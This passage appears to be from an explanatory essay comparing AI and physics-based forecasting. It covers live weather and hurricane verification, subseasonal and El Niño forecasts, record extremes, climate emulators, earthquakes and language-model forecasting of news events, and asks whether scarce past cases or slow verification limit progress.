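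The live forecasts also had weaknesses that developers expected from earlier tests. The AIFS predicted the positions of tropical cyclones much better than the IFS did, but it made the storms too weak. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, the AIFS ensemble was also worse than the physics-based one at predicting temperature at the 100-hectopascal level. At short lead times, it scored worse than the physics-based ensemble against IFS analyses, but not against observations from weather stations and balloons.

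In October 2025 ECMWF's technical advisory committee noted a small loss of skill over the previous 12 months in the AIFS and several other machine-learning models. The committee gave no cause. The weather may have been harder to predict that year, or the networks may have become slightly out of date because, after they were trained, ECMWF changed the assimilation system that produced their starting states.

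### When the starting analysis changes

Such changes can make forecasts much worse. In May 2026 ECMWF upgraded the IFS again, with a new sea-ice model, better representation of snow on the ice and closer coupling between ocean and atmosphere, which also altered the analysis. When developers started the old AIFS from the new analysis, its errors in near-surface temperature rose by up to 20%, as Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2*. The new starting states were more realistic in some respects, but the network had been trained on the old ones.

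ECMWF launched a second version of the AIFS with the new IFS on 12 May. The developers had only five months of data from early versions of the new analysis, covering mid-May to September 2024 and December 2024. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of using it. When the developers used the new data alone for the last stage of training, the network either overfitted or failed to learn how the new analysis behaved, depending on how large they made each adjustment. Mixing the new data with older operational analyses worked better.

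The second version beat the first when both started from the new analysis. But its Arctic temperature errors from January to March 2026 were up to 30% larger than those of the first version started from the old analysis. Each version was scored against its own starting analysis, so part of the increase may come from the new analysis being harder to match. Near the ground, the second version's losses were less evident when forecasts were compared with observations. Chantry and colleagues expect more data from the new system, covering more of the year, to help.

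In this episode, the developers could immediately check any forecast for those five months against a complete analysis, but they had too few examples, especially of Arctic winter. This small test favours abundant data over easy checking as the explanation of progress, though only for the last stage of training and for one change of analysis.

Seo's team measured the effect of unfamiliar starting states on more networks. They ran GraphCast, Aurora, FengWu and the AIFS for 24 dates in 2023, starting from either ERA5 or the analysis of the Global Forecast System (GFS), the main US physics-based model. The GFS starts generally gave larger errors. But the team scored every forecast against ERA5, which put the GFS starts at a disadvantage, and they caution that the result doesn't mean ERA5 is more accurate.

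They then adjusted each starting state, without retraining the network, until the network's own short forecast better matched real observations. This removed much of the short-range loss. The main experiment used observations from up to six hours after the nominal start, so it doesn't yet show that the method solves the problem for live forecasts.

### The American models

NOAA has run three AI systems operationally since December 2025. The first, AIGFS, makes a single forecast. NOAA's developers built it by training GraphCast further (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025, *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*). A 16-day forecast uses 0.3% of the computing that the GFS needs and takes about 40 minutes, as Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*.

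The second system, AIGEFS, is an ensemble. In Project EAGLE, NOAA's development programme for such models, researchers continued training GraphCast on recent NOAA analyses and saved the network at several points. They formed 31 ensemble members from these saved versions. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports NOAA's early finding that AIGEFS forecasts stay skilful 18 to 24 hours longer than those of GEFS, the agency's physics-based ensemble.

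NOAA's third system, HGEFS, pools the members of both ensembles, and it consistently beat each of them in initial testing. This suggests that the AI and physics-based forecasts make partly different errors, which cancel when combined. All these figures come from NOAA itself, from around the launch, so they are weaker evidence than a year of published scores would be.

### A comparison with shared starting states

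When two centres' live forecasts differ in accuracy, the cause may be the forecast model or the analysis it started from. To separate the two, a World Meteorological Organization project collected ten-day forecasts from 11 institutions for 122 dates in 2024 (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026, *WP-MIP*). One set started from each centre's own analysis and another from ECMWF's. These are hindcasts, but the organisers chose 2024 to avoid the years the networks had trained on. They spaced the dates three days apart so that successive forecasts would be nearly independent.

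In the first results, for temperature at the 500-hectopascal level, every physics-based model improved when it started from ECMWF's analysis, and the German model then did as well as ECMWF's own model. So some of ECMWF's lead over other centres comes from its starting states rather than its forecast model.

The Canadian and American networks also made better forecasts three to seven days ahead when they started from ECMWF's analysis. Both use GraphCast's design and had trained on ERA5 and ECMWF analyses. ECMWF's analysis may be a better estimate of the weather, or the networks may just forecast best from the kind of initial state they trained on. Germany's weather service has a network trained on a German reanalysis instead. If that network also improves when it starts from ECMWF's analysis, a better estimate will be the more likely explanation.

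The networks based on GraphCast's design had about the same RMSE as ECMWF's physics-based model, and ECMWF's own network had a lower RMSE. China's network had the lowest of all after day seven, but it achieved this by blurring its forecasts, because its developers had trained it to reduce errors as far as day ten. It weakened even wind patterns 8,000 km across. By day ten, all the networks had weakened patterns smaller than about 2,000 km.

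Canada, Britain and ECMWF also entered hybrid models. These run a physics-based simulation but keep pulling its largest patterns, those over 2,000 or 2,500 km across, towards an AI forecast. The RMSE of the Canadian and British hybrids was close to that of ECMWF's physics-based model, and the hybrids kept far more fine detail than the networks that guided them. The detail raised their RMSE by 0.1–0.2 °C, though much of that increase may be due to the double penalty.

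McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues expect developers to include 2024 in the training data of later networks, which would invalidate the test. Live forecasts don't lose their value as evidence this way, as long as someone saves them.

### Two hurricane seasons

The most carefully scored live trial is in hurricane forecasting. Every six hours, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) study many models and issue an official forecast of each storm's position and strongest winds. After the season, they score the forecasts and the models against a "best track", their final reconstruction of each storm. The centre first used AI models in live operations in 2025, including one from Google DeepMind.

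Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, give the results in nautical miles. Converted to kilometres, the average errors in position were:

| Region and lead time | Forecasts | DeepMind | Official forecast | ECMWF physics-based | GFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 3 days | 103 | 123 | 151 | 190 | 238 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 59 | 321 | 312 | 323 | 671 |
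| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 87 | 84 | 97 | 131 | 145 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 49 | 162 | 207 | 252 | 295 |

DeepMind's three-day errors in the Atlantic were 18% smaller than those of the official forecast, but at five days the official forecast was slightly better. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's errors were clearly smaller at both lead times. Every row compares the systems on the same cases. The comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five Pacific ones because DeepMind's forecasts weren't available yet.

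NHC staff could use DeepMind's output, so the model may have improved the official forecast it was compared with. They also change their forecasts gradually, at some loss of accuracy, because a predicted track that swings back and forth makes it hard to plan an evacuation. The physics-based models' errors are partly due to their speed, because when a model finishes too late for the forecast in progress, the NHC takes the model's previous run and shifts it to match the storm's current position.

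DeepMind did less well on wind speed. Its average three-day error in the Atlantic was 14.6 knots (27 km/h), the same as the official forecast's and about half that of a simple baseline that uses past storms and recent trends. In the eastern Pacific its error was 12.9 knots, compared with 10.5 for the official forecast.

The AIFS had lower track errors than the official forecast that season but essentially no skill at predicting intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the intensity error to a third of its previous size in tests on the 2025 storms. So far the correction applies only to the single forecast, not to the ensemble.

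DeepMind's early results for 2026 look similar. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports scores up to 6 September from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. Across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors of any publicly available model in his comparison, which didn't include ECMWF's. Its five-day track errors were up to 30% smaller than the official forecast's. On intensity, it roughly matched the official forecast, while HCCA, a weighted combination of models that corrects for their past biases, did best.

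An average error can miss how steady a forecast is and how soon it settles on the right track. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii that month, DeepMind had the smallest track errors overall, but its forecasts jumped around much more than the official ones, and Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

### How many storms it takes

Forecasts of everyday weather can be scored quickly. A month contains about ten starting dates spaced as far apart as those in WP-MIP. For each date, errors are measured across the whole globe, which has many separate weather systems, so a consistent 10% advantage can show up within weeks.

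Forecasts for a single storm can also be scored within days. Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025) reported results that Franklin shared in August 2025, in which DeepMind's model ranked first on both track and intensity for the first three days. But over the whole Atlantic season, the model was only about level with the official forecast on intensity. The NHC published its full verification on 30 March 2026, five months after Hurricane Melissa, the season's last Category 5 storm, reached Jamaica.

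Even a full season contains few independent cases. The 103 three-day Atlantic forecasts come from at most 11 named storms, and successive forecasts of the same storm tend to have similar errors.

Suppose one model puts a storm within some chosen distance of its true position 70% of the time and another does so 60% of the time. With 15 storms for each model, chance alone gives the difference between their hit rates a standard error of 17 percentage points, which would swamp the real difference of 10. Statisticians commonly ask for enough cases to detect a real difference 80% of the time, while declaring a difference between equally good models only 5% of the time. For two separate sets of storms, the number of independent cases needed for each model is

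$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.7\times0.3+0.6\times0.4)}{(0.7-0.6)^2}\approx 353$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% requirement and the 0.84 from the 80% requirement. With 15 storms a year and each storm counted as one case, collecting 353 cases would take over 23 seasons.

Forecasting the same storms with both models shortens the wait. Some storms are easy and both models get them right, while others fool both. Neither kind helps to tell the models apart, but with separate sets of storms, one model can look better just because it drew the easy ones. Suppose that out of 100 shared storms, both models hit 55, both miss 25, only the better model hits 15 and only the worse one hits 5. The hit rates are still 70% and 60%, but the models disagree on just 20% of storms. The calculation becomes

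$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.20-0.10^2)}{0.10^2}\approx 149$$

That is about ten seasons instead of 23. The more often the models agree, the fewer storms it takes to detect the same difference. Measuring errors in kilometres usually helps further, because it distinguishes small errors from large ones. Combining storms from several oceans, as Franklin did, usually helps too.

For the strongest storms, though, the wait is impractically long. The Atlantic had three Category 5 hurricanes in 2025, the second-highest number on record, and even at that rate it would take about 50 seasons to collect 149 of them. Hindcasts help only a little, because a fair test has to leave out the years used for training. A network trained on data through 2021 can be tested on four complete seasons, 2022 to 2025, or about 60 storms of all strengths at 15 a year.

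Models also change faster than the evidence accumulates. ECMWF replaced the first AIFS ensemble after ten months. With the same upgrade, it stopped its experimental runs of outside networks such as Aurora and FourCastNet, ending their live records there. Developers can run a new version on old storms, but this produces hindcasts rather than live forecasts.

The delay has mostly affected how soon forecasters could rely on the models. Wallace Hogsett, the NHC's science operations officer, told the National Weather Service that the centre tested AI tools thoroughly before using them in any operational decision and brought them in as forecasters gained experience during the 2025 season. Developers did not have to wait for that experience. Google DeepMind had developed GraphCast, GenCast and then FGN, training and testing each on archived weather, before the NHC published its first official scores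 for an AI model.

Live results helped confirm which findings from past data held up. They supported the predicted gains in everyday weather and cyclone tracks, and they made the weakness in cyclone intensity clear. ECMWF's developers could test their correction for that weakness on a season that was already over, so they didn't have to wait for years of new storms.

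## Forecasting problems where past cases or timely checks are scarce

Some other forecasts are as easy to score as weather forecasts once the outcome is known, but they have few comparable past cases, or their outcomes take years to arrive. Comparing them with ten-day weather forecasts gives only a rough idea of whether scarce past cases or slow checks do more harm, because some events may be hard to predict however much data there is.

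### Three and four weeks ahead

*AIFS-SUBS* (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026) describes ECMWF's first neural network built for forecasts two to six weeks ahead. The paper explains that most of the information in a forecast's starting state is lost within two to three weeks. At this range, forecasters try to predict whether a whole week will be warmer or wetter than usual, rather than the weather on a particular day, and they look for clues in slowly changing patterns in the tropics, the stratosphere and the ocean.

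ECMWF has run a live competition for such forecasts, the AI Weather Quest, since August 2025. Every week, teams forecast temperature, pressure and rainfall for days 19–25 and days 26–32. For each place and time of year, the organisers divide past weather into five equally common ranges, and the teams give a probability for each range. With $Y_k$ the forecast probability of the lowest $k$ ranges together, and $O_k$ equal to 1 if the outcome fell in one of them and 0 otherwise, the error and the skill are

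$$\text{RPS}=\sum_{k=1}^{5}(Y_k-O_k)^2,\qquad \text{RPSS}=1-\frac{\text{RPS}}{\text{RPS}_{\text{climatology}}}$$

Climatology here means a forecast of 20% for each of five temperature ranges. A skill of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than climatology, according to ECMWF's *Evaluation System*. Suppose a team gives the ranges, from coldest to hottest, probabilities of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%. If the week falls in the hottest range, the team's error is 0.765 against 1.2 for climatology, a skill of 0.36. If it falls in the coldest, the error is 1.765 and the skill is −0.47. This modest lean towards heat loses more skill in the coldest case than it gains in the hottest, so a team has to be right fairly often to stay above zero.

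Most teams struggled to beat climatology. *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) covers the competition's first two 13-week periods, from September 2025 to February 2026. Among the leading teams' best models, five beat climatology at both lead times in the autumn and seven did so in the winter. MicroDuet, which uses machine learning to correct ECMWF's physics-based forecasts, won in both seasons and significantly outperformed the IFS for every variable and lead time. The best model that used no physics-based forecast, a version of the AIFS, showed few significant improvements over the IFS except for rainfall.

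The winning team's paper, *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026), reports that in the autumn MicroDuet also beat the bias-corrected physics-based forecasts of six national and international agencies, and the average of all six. On its *AI Weather Quest* page, the team claims to have doubled the skill of ECMWF's bias-corrected forecasts. A forecast with twice a small skill score can still be far from perfect, but leading every rival in live forecasts is meaningful evidence of progress.

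AIFS-SUBS is a network that forecasts at this range without a physics-based forecast to correct. It moves forward in steps of 24 hours instead of six, so a six-week forecast takes 42 steps instead of 168 and errors have fewer chances to accumulate. In tests on 2007–2011, it performed about as well as the IFS in weeks two to six. In the tropics it was better in week two but worse for some variables, including temperature near the ground, in weeks five and six. A version trained on ERA5 alone entered the live competition, and its average score over 29 weeks was similar to that of the IFS. The IFS was better on temperature and the network on rainfall in week three.

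Some of AIFS-SUBS's best results concern very few events. The Madden–Julian Oscillation is a region of heavy tropical cloud and rain that travels eastward over several weeks. AIFS-SUBS predicted its cloud pattern with useful accuracy up to 33 days ahead, compared with 25 for the IFS. In a sudden stratospheric warming, the high-altitude winds that circle the Arctic in winter break down. Half the AIFS-SUBS forecasts starting on 13 January 2009 predicted the breakdown that occurred later that month, while none of the IFS forecasts did. But the five test years contained only four such warmings, and Schloer and colleagues warn that the advantage on tropical cloud may also depend on the years they chose.

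Developers of forecasts three or four weeks ahead have a short archive to work with, and any year they use to test a network can't be used to train it. A ten-day model can be tested on one year, because a year contains many separate weather systems. The patterns that matter at three or four weeks occur only a handful of times a year, so Schloer and colleagues set aside five years for testing and trained on the other 41. Researchers in the field usually test on about twenty years, which would have left 26 for training.

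Conventional systems also need past years to correct biases in their rainfall forecasts. Forecasters compare each new forecast with about 20 years of hindcasts from the same model, and they have to produce the hindcasts again whenever the model changes. *QuantWeather* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a network to give probabilities for the five rainfall ranges directly, partly on the ranked probability score. In the paper's own tests, the network beat ECMWF's forecasts and an earlier network, FuXi-S2S. The gain came from a better-chosen score, though the network still needed two decades of ERA5 data to define the ranges.

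### El Niño

El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that shifts rainfall around the world, returns every two to seven years. A century of records therefore contains between 15 and 50 events, far too few for a large network to learn from directly.

In *Deep learning for multi-year ENSO forecasts*, Ham, Kim and Luo (2019) compensated for the shortage of observations by first training a convolutional network on thousands of years of Pacific temperatures simulated by many climate models. They then trained it further on a reanalysis of the real ocean for 1871–1973. In hindcasts for 1984–2017, the network gave useful forecasts up to about a year and a half ahead and clearly outperformed the physics-based systems of the time.

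Climate models have biases in the Pacific, so the simulated events were imperfect, and the later training on real data was meant to correct for that. The result fits the view that abundant data drove progress if simulations count as data. Hassabis's criteria cover it either way, because they accept an accurate simulator in place of a record of past cases. The result is less secure than those for ten-day weather, because the 34 test years include perhaps 5 to 17 El Niño events and a live forecast made a year and a half ahead takes that long to check.

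### Heat, cold and wind records

Record-breaking weather has no precedent in the archive, at least for that place and time of year. A network that can only interpolate between past cases should therefore forecast such weather poorly.

The first comparisons looked at more moderate extremes. In *Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?*, Olivetti and Messori examined temperature and wind in 2020, including the most extreme 5% of values. Pangu-Weather and GraphCast were competitive with HRES in most regions, though the results varied with the type of extreme and the lead time. However, a normal archive contains many past examples of 5% extremes.

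Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked only at values that broke the ERA5 record for 1979–2017 at the same grid point and in the same calendar month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in the data for 2020, many of them from neighbouring points in the same event. HRES had smaller errors on these cases than the networks GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi at nearly all lead times. The networks predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks have a structural problem with extrapolation.

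The selection of cases is another possible explanation. Suppose that, given today's weather, tomorrow's temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 35 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and that the old record is 38 °C. The chance of a new record is then 6.7%. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 35 °C. But on days when the record is broken, the average temperature is 38.9 °C, so this ideal forecast is 3.9 °C too low. On days above 40 °C, it is 5.6 °C too low on average. Even an ideal forecast therefore has an error that grows with the margin by which the record is broken.

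GraphCast's developers trained it to forecast something close to this average, while HRES is a single simulation that isn't pulled toward the middle. Because choosing cases by their outcome can mislead, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on cases in which the forecast broke the record instead, and HRES still did better. But *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) covers the same year and the same networks on a coarser grid, and scores every model against the same reference. For two-day forecasts of heat and cold records, all three networks had smaller errors than HRES when measured against ERA5, and larger errors when measured against the starting states of HRES. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on observed records with either reference. So there is decent evidence that the networks are weaker on wind, but the temperature ranking depends on which of the two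 ECMWF records is used as the reference.

### Probabilities for records

An ensemble can avoid the problem with averages by giving a realistic probability of a record. The usual measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of a record scores 0.49 if the record is broken and 0.09 if it isn't. Researchers average the score over all cases, including those without a record, so forecasters can't expect to improve it by exaggerating the danger.

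*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, October 2026) compares the operational versions of GenCast and FGN with ENS on heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, GenCast's Brier score for record heat was 21% better than ENS's, and FGN's was 24% better. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every member of ENS, compared with 11–21% for GenCast and 9–17% for FGN.

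Much of that last gap arises because ENS members are too similar to one another near the ground, a well-known fault. When Wessel and colleagues applied a simple statistical correction based on ENS forecasts from 2018 and 2019, the share of missed records fell to 9–16%. But the corrected ensemble predicted records too often, and its Brier score was only 14% better than the original's. The networks still had a real advantage over the corrected ensemble.

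The choice of reference matters even more here than for average weather. The starting states of HRES contain 795,818 cases of record heat in 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. When checked against ERA5, the two networks no longer had a consistent lead. Wessel and colleagues therefore checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, where FGN's Brier score for records was 10% better than that of ENS three days ahead and 19% better three and a half days ahead. The station results support their main result, but with smaller margins.

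Their definition of a record somewhat favored FGN. They compared 2022 with the years up to 2017, but according to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the version of FGN that made the 2022 forecasts had trained on data through 2021. Its training data may therefore have included hotter precedents for some of the "records". Van Velthoven and colleagues used all the years up to 2021 and still found that four AI ensembles beat ENS on heat and cold. With ERA5 as the reference, the AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than ENS for heat two days ahead, and 2–10% better ten days ahead, on a version of the CRPS that counts only values beyond the old record. Three of the four also beat ENS on wind records, but the fourth, a small version of GenCast, did worse.

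These gains can come from avoiding false alarms rather than from predicting the records that were broken. For two-day heat forecasts, about 99% of FGN's improvement came from cases in which no record occurred, because ENS had given too much probability to records that didn't happen. That improvement is useful, but it is weak evidence of how a network handles unfamiliar heat. Van Velthoven and colleagues found the networks' largest relative advantage in heat more than two local standard deviations beyond the old record, but they had only 28 such cases, several of which may belong to the same heatwave.

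Record heat in Brussels can also resemble ordinary heat elsewhere, and a network like GraphCast applies the same learned functions everywhere. The experiment that withheld the strongest tropical cyclones from training left no examples from any ocean. The two sets of results can therefore both be right, because networks may fail on a kind of weather absent from their training data but still manage a local record if the data include similar weather from other places.

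### Thousands of years of heatwaves

Long heatwaves are a harder case, because a forecaster must predict whether a whole fortnight will be extreme. Miloshevich, Cozian and colleagues (2023) asked in *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* how many years of data a network would need to predict 14-day heatwaves over France. Since no real archive is long enough to answer this, they generated 8,000 years of weather with a simplified climate model.

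The network takes in soil moisture and the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, and gives the probability that a heatwave will start some days later. With enough training data, it beat climatology up to 15 days ahead using the pressure patterns alone. Soil moisture helped at much longer lead times, because dry ground can't cool by evaporation and stays dry for weeks.

With only 100 years of training data, the forecasts were much worse. The network generally could not use pressure patterns from the whole northern hemisphere, and did best when the researchers gave it only those from the North Atlantic and Europe. With a few thousand years, the hemispheric patterns became more useful than the regional ones, and adding data still increased the skill that came from them.

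GraphCast needed only 39 years of data, largely because every day supplies examples of the six-hour changes it learns. Miloshevich's network has to learn the link between today's weather and a rare event directly. If an extreme heatwave comes once in 20 summers, 100 years of data contain only five, and 8,000 years contain 400.

The figure of several thousand years applies to this design and this simulated climate, so it isn't a general requirement for forecasting heatwaves. The experiment still isolates the effect of data unusually well, because the researchers varied the number of years while keeping the event and scoring method the same, and they could check every forecast immediately.

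### Climate projection

Climate researchers can simulate as much weather as they have the computing power for, but they have observed the planet warm under rising carbon dioxide only once. They also can't check a projection for 2060 until that year.

An emulator is a network that imitates a climate model or a reanalysis with a fraction of the computation. *Stochastic Climate Emulation at Reduced Cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) describes one that was trained on ERA5 and run from 1940 to 2025 with observed sea temperatures, sea ice and carbon dioxide as inputs. It reproduced the rise in global near-surface temperature with an error of 0.05 °C, and it also ran for 1,000 simulated years without drifting. The small temperature error is less impressive than it looks, because the emulator was given the warming of the oceans and had trained on most of those years.

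McGibbon and colleagues also repeated the run with carbon dioxide fixed at its 1940 level but kept the observed warming of the sea. The warming trend for 1980–2019 fell to about half. Warmer seas should have warmed the land even without extra carbon dioxide, so the drop is too large to be physical. Carbon dioxide and land temperature rise together in ERA5, and the emulator had apparently learned to use carbon dioxide as a shortcut for predicting land temperature. Comparing its output with the recorded years would not have revealed this fault, because the shortcut works in all of them.

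As with Wei's bison diet, the record lacks the comparison researchers need, a version of the last eighty years with less carbon dioxide. Physics-based climate models can supply that comparison because researchers can set carbon dioxide to any level in them. But an emulator trained on those simulations would also inherit the models' errors, and for projections, researchers have no early way to find out how large those errors are.

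The AIMIP project gives developers of AI climate models a common protocol for comparing results, and McGibbon's group adapted a related emulator to it. The protocol removes differences in how groups set up their tests, but developers must still wait to check projections against the real climate. Until then, comparisons have to rely on past decades or on agreement with simulations. Scoring models against past data can also be difficult. The same tracking program found 65 tropical cyclones a year in one version of ERA5 and 51 in another because the two versions had been converted to a 1° grid by different methods.

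### Earthquakes

Seismologists record the time, place and magnitude of every earthquake their instruments detect, and their catalogues go back decades. If they forecast how many earthquakes a region will have tomorrow, they can check the forecast the day after. In theory, this makes earthquake forecasting a good problem for machine learning.

The method to beat is a statistical model called ETAS, in which every earthquake temporarily raises the chance of others. With $\mu$ the steady background rate, and earthquakes of magnitude $M_i$ at times $t_i$, the expected rate at time $t$ is

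$$\lambda(t)=\mu+\sum_{t_i<t}\frac{K\,10^{\alpha(M_i-M_0)}}{(t-t_i+c)^{p}}$$

Here $M_0$ is the smallest magnitude in the catalogue, and seismologists fit $K$, $\alpha$, $c$ and $p$ to past data. With $p$ equal to 1 and a very small $c$, an earthquake adds a tenth as much to the rate after ten days as after one. In *EarthquakeNPP*, Stockman, Lawson and Werner (2024) tested several neural networks against a carefully implemented version of ETAS on Californian catalogues, and none of the networks did better.

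In 2018 a team reported in *Nature* that a deep neural network with 13,451 parameters could predict where aftershocks would occur. *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction* (Mignan and Broccardo, 2019) matched its performance with a two-parameter formula.

Long catalogues also contain few of the large earthquakes that people most want to forecast. Earthquakes generally become about ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude, so a catalogue with 100,000 earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more will contain roughly ten of magnitude 6 or more. But that can't explain why neural networks have improved forecasts of small earthquakes so little, since small earthquakes are plentiful. Nobody can measure the stress along a fault many kilometres underground the way satellites measure the atmosphere, so the catalogues may omit most of what a forecast would need.

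### News events

Language models can also give probabilities for events such as elections, court rulings and ceasefires. Forecasting websites have kept thousands of such questions with their answers, so it seems possible to run hindcasts on them. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 5,516 yes-or-no questions for *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*.

A weather network trained on data through 2017 has no information about the storms of 2018, but the training text of a language model built from web pages up to 2024 may well include the result of a 2022 election. If the model gives the winner a 90% chance, nobody can tell whether it forecast the result or reproduced it from that text. Halawi and colleagues therefore tested their system only on questions posted on forecasting websites after the models' training text ended, which left 914 questions. The system searched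 for earlier news articles before answering. Its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the combined forecasts of the websites' users. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

Those results come from models several generations old, and newer ones may do much better. But each new model is trained on more recent text, so fewer past questions can test it fairly. Searching for news can also reveal the answer if someone has updated an article without changing its date.

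Live tournaments avoid these problems but require waiting for the outcomes. Metaculus' *Announcing the Winners of the Q1 2025 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament* names the top three bots, which won about $17,000 between them, and mentions seven others that shared another $12,752. The prizes show which bots did best that quarter, but not whether any of them could beat a good human forecaster.

### Few cases, late answers or a limit on predictability

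| Problem | Past cases | Wait for a live answer | AI against the best older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather up to ten days ahead | 56,980 global states in GraphCast's training | Up to 10 days | Ahead on most scores |
| Weeks three and four | A few helpful slow patterns a year | 25–32 days | Networks about level with the IFS; machine-learning corrections of the IFS ahead |
| El Niño | 15–50 events in a century | Up to a year and a half | Ahead in hindcasts after training on simulations |
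| Local heat records | None at the same place and time of year, but similar heat elsewhere | Days | Ensembles ahead, by a margin that depends on the reference |
| Two-week heatwaves over France | A handful in a century | Up to about a month | Ahead of climatology in simulations |
| Climate projection | One observed warming | Decades | Cheaper, but nobody can yet show that it is more accurate |
| Earthquakes | Many small, few large | A day for daily forecasts | Little or no gain |
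| News events | 5,516 questions in one collection | Often weeks or months | Behind the crowd in 2024 |

The time it takes to check a forecast is a poor guide to how much machine learning helped on these problems. Daily earthquake forecasts have the shortest wait and showed the smallest gain, while a neural network did well on El Niño forecasts that take up to a year and a half to check. The wait matters less where researchers can use hindcasts, which test a model on past events. The number of past cases is a somewhat better guide, but small earthquakes, which are plentiful, are a clear exception, and eight very different problems are too few to establish a pattern.

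In one case, the main cause of the poor forecasts must have been a shortage of data rather than a physical limit. Miloshevich's network forecast heatwaves poorly after training on 100 years of data. The heatwaves were just as predictable as when it trained on several thousand years, because they came from the same simulated climate.

At three and four weeks, MicroDuet's lead shows that neither the IFS nor the networks that only matched it had reached the limit of predictability. The lead doesn't show what those networks lacked. They may have had too few examples of the slow patterns, but AIFS-SUBS also has no ocean model, and its developers trained it on forecasts of at most three days. They could test for a shortage of examples by training the same design on simulated weather, once with 41 years and once with several thousand, and scoring both versions on other simulated years. For earthquakes,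 the same test would need a trustworthy simulator of real faults. Without one, researchers can't tell from the scores whether they lack underground measurements or have reached a true limit on predictability.

Late checks and a shortage of past cases to learn from are difficult to separate because a long forecast period often causes both. The 86 years from 1940 to 2025 contain over 31,000 one-day outcomes but only two complete, non-overlapping 30-year outcomes.

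News events are a partial exception. Thousands of past questions about them have known answers, but those answers may be in a language model's training data. Developers could train a model only on text written before 2016, say, and use questions from the next ten years as hindcasts. If forecasting then improved much faster than it does when developers have to wait for new events, that would mean the wait had been slowing progress.
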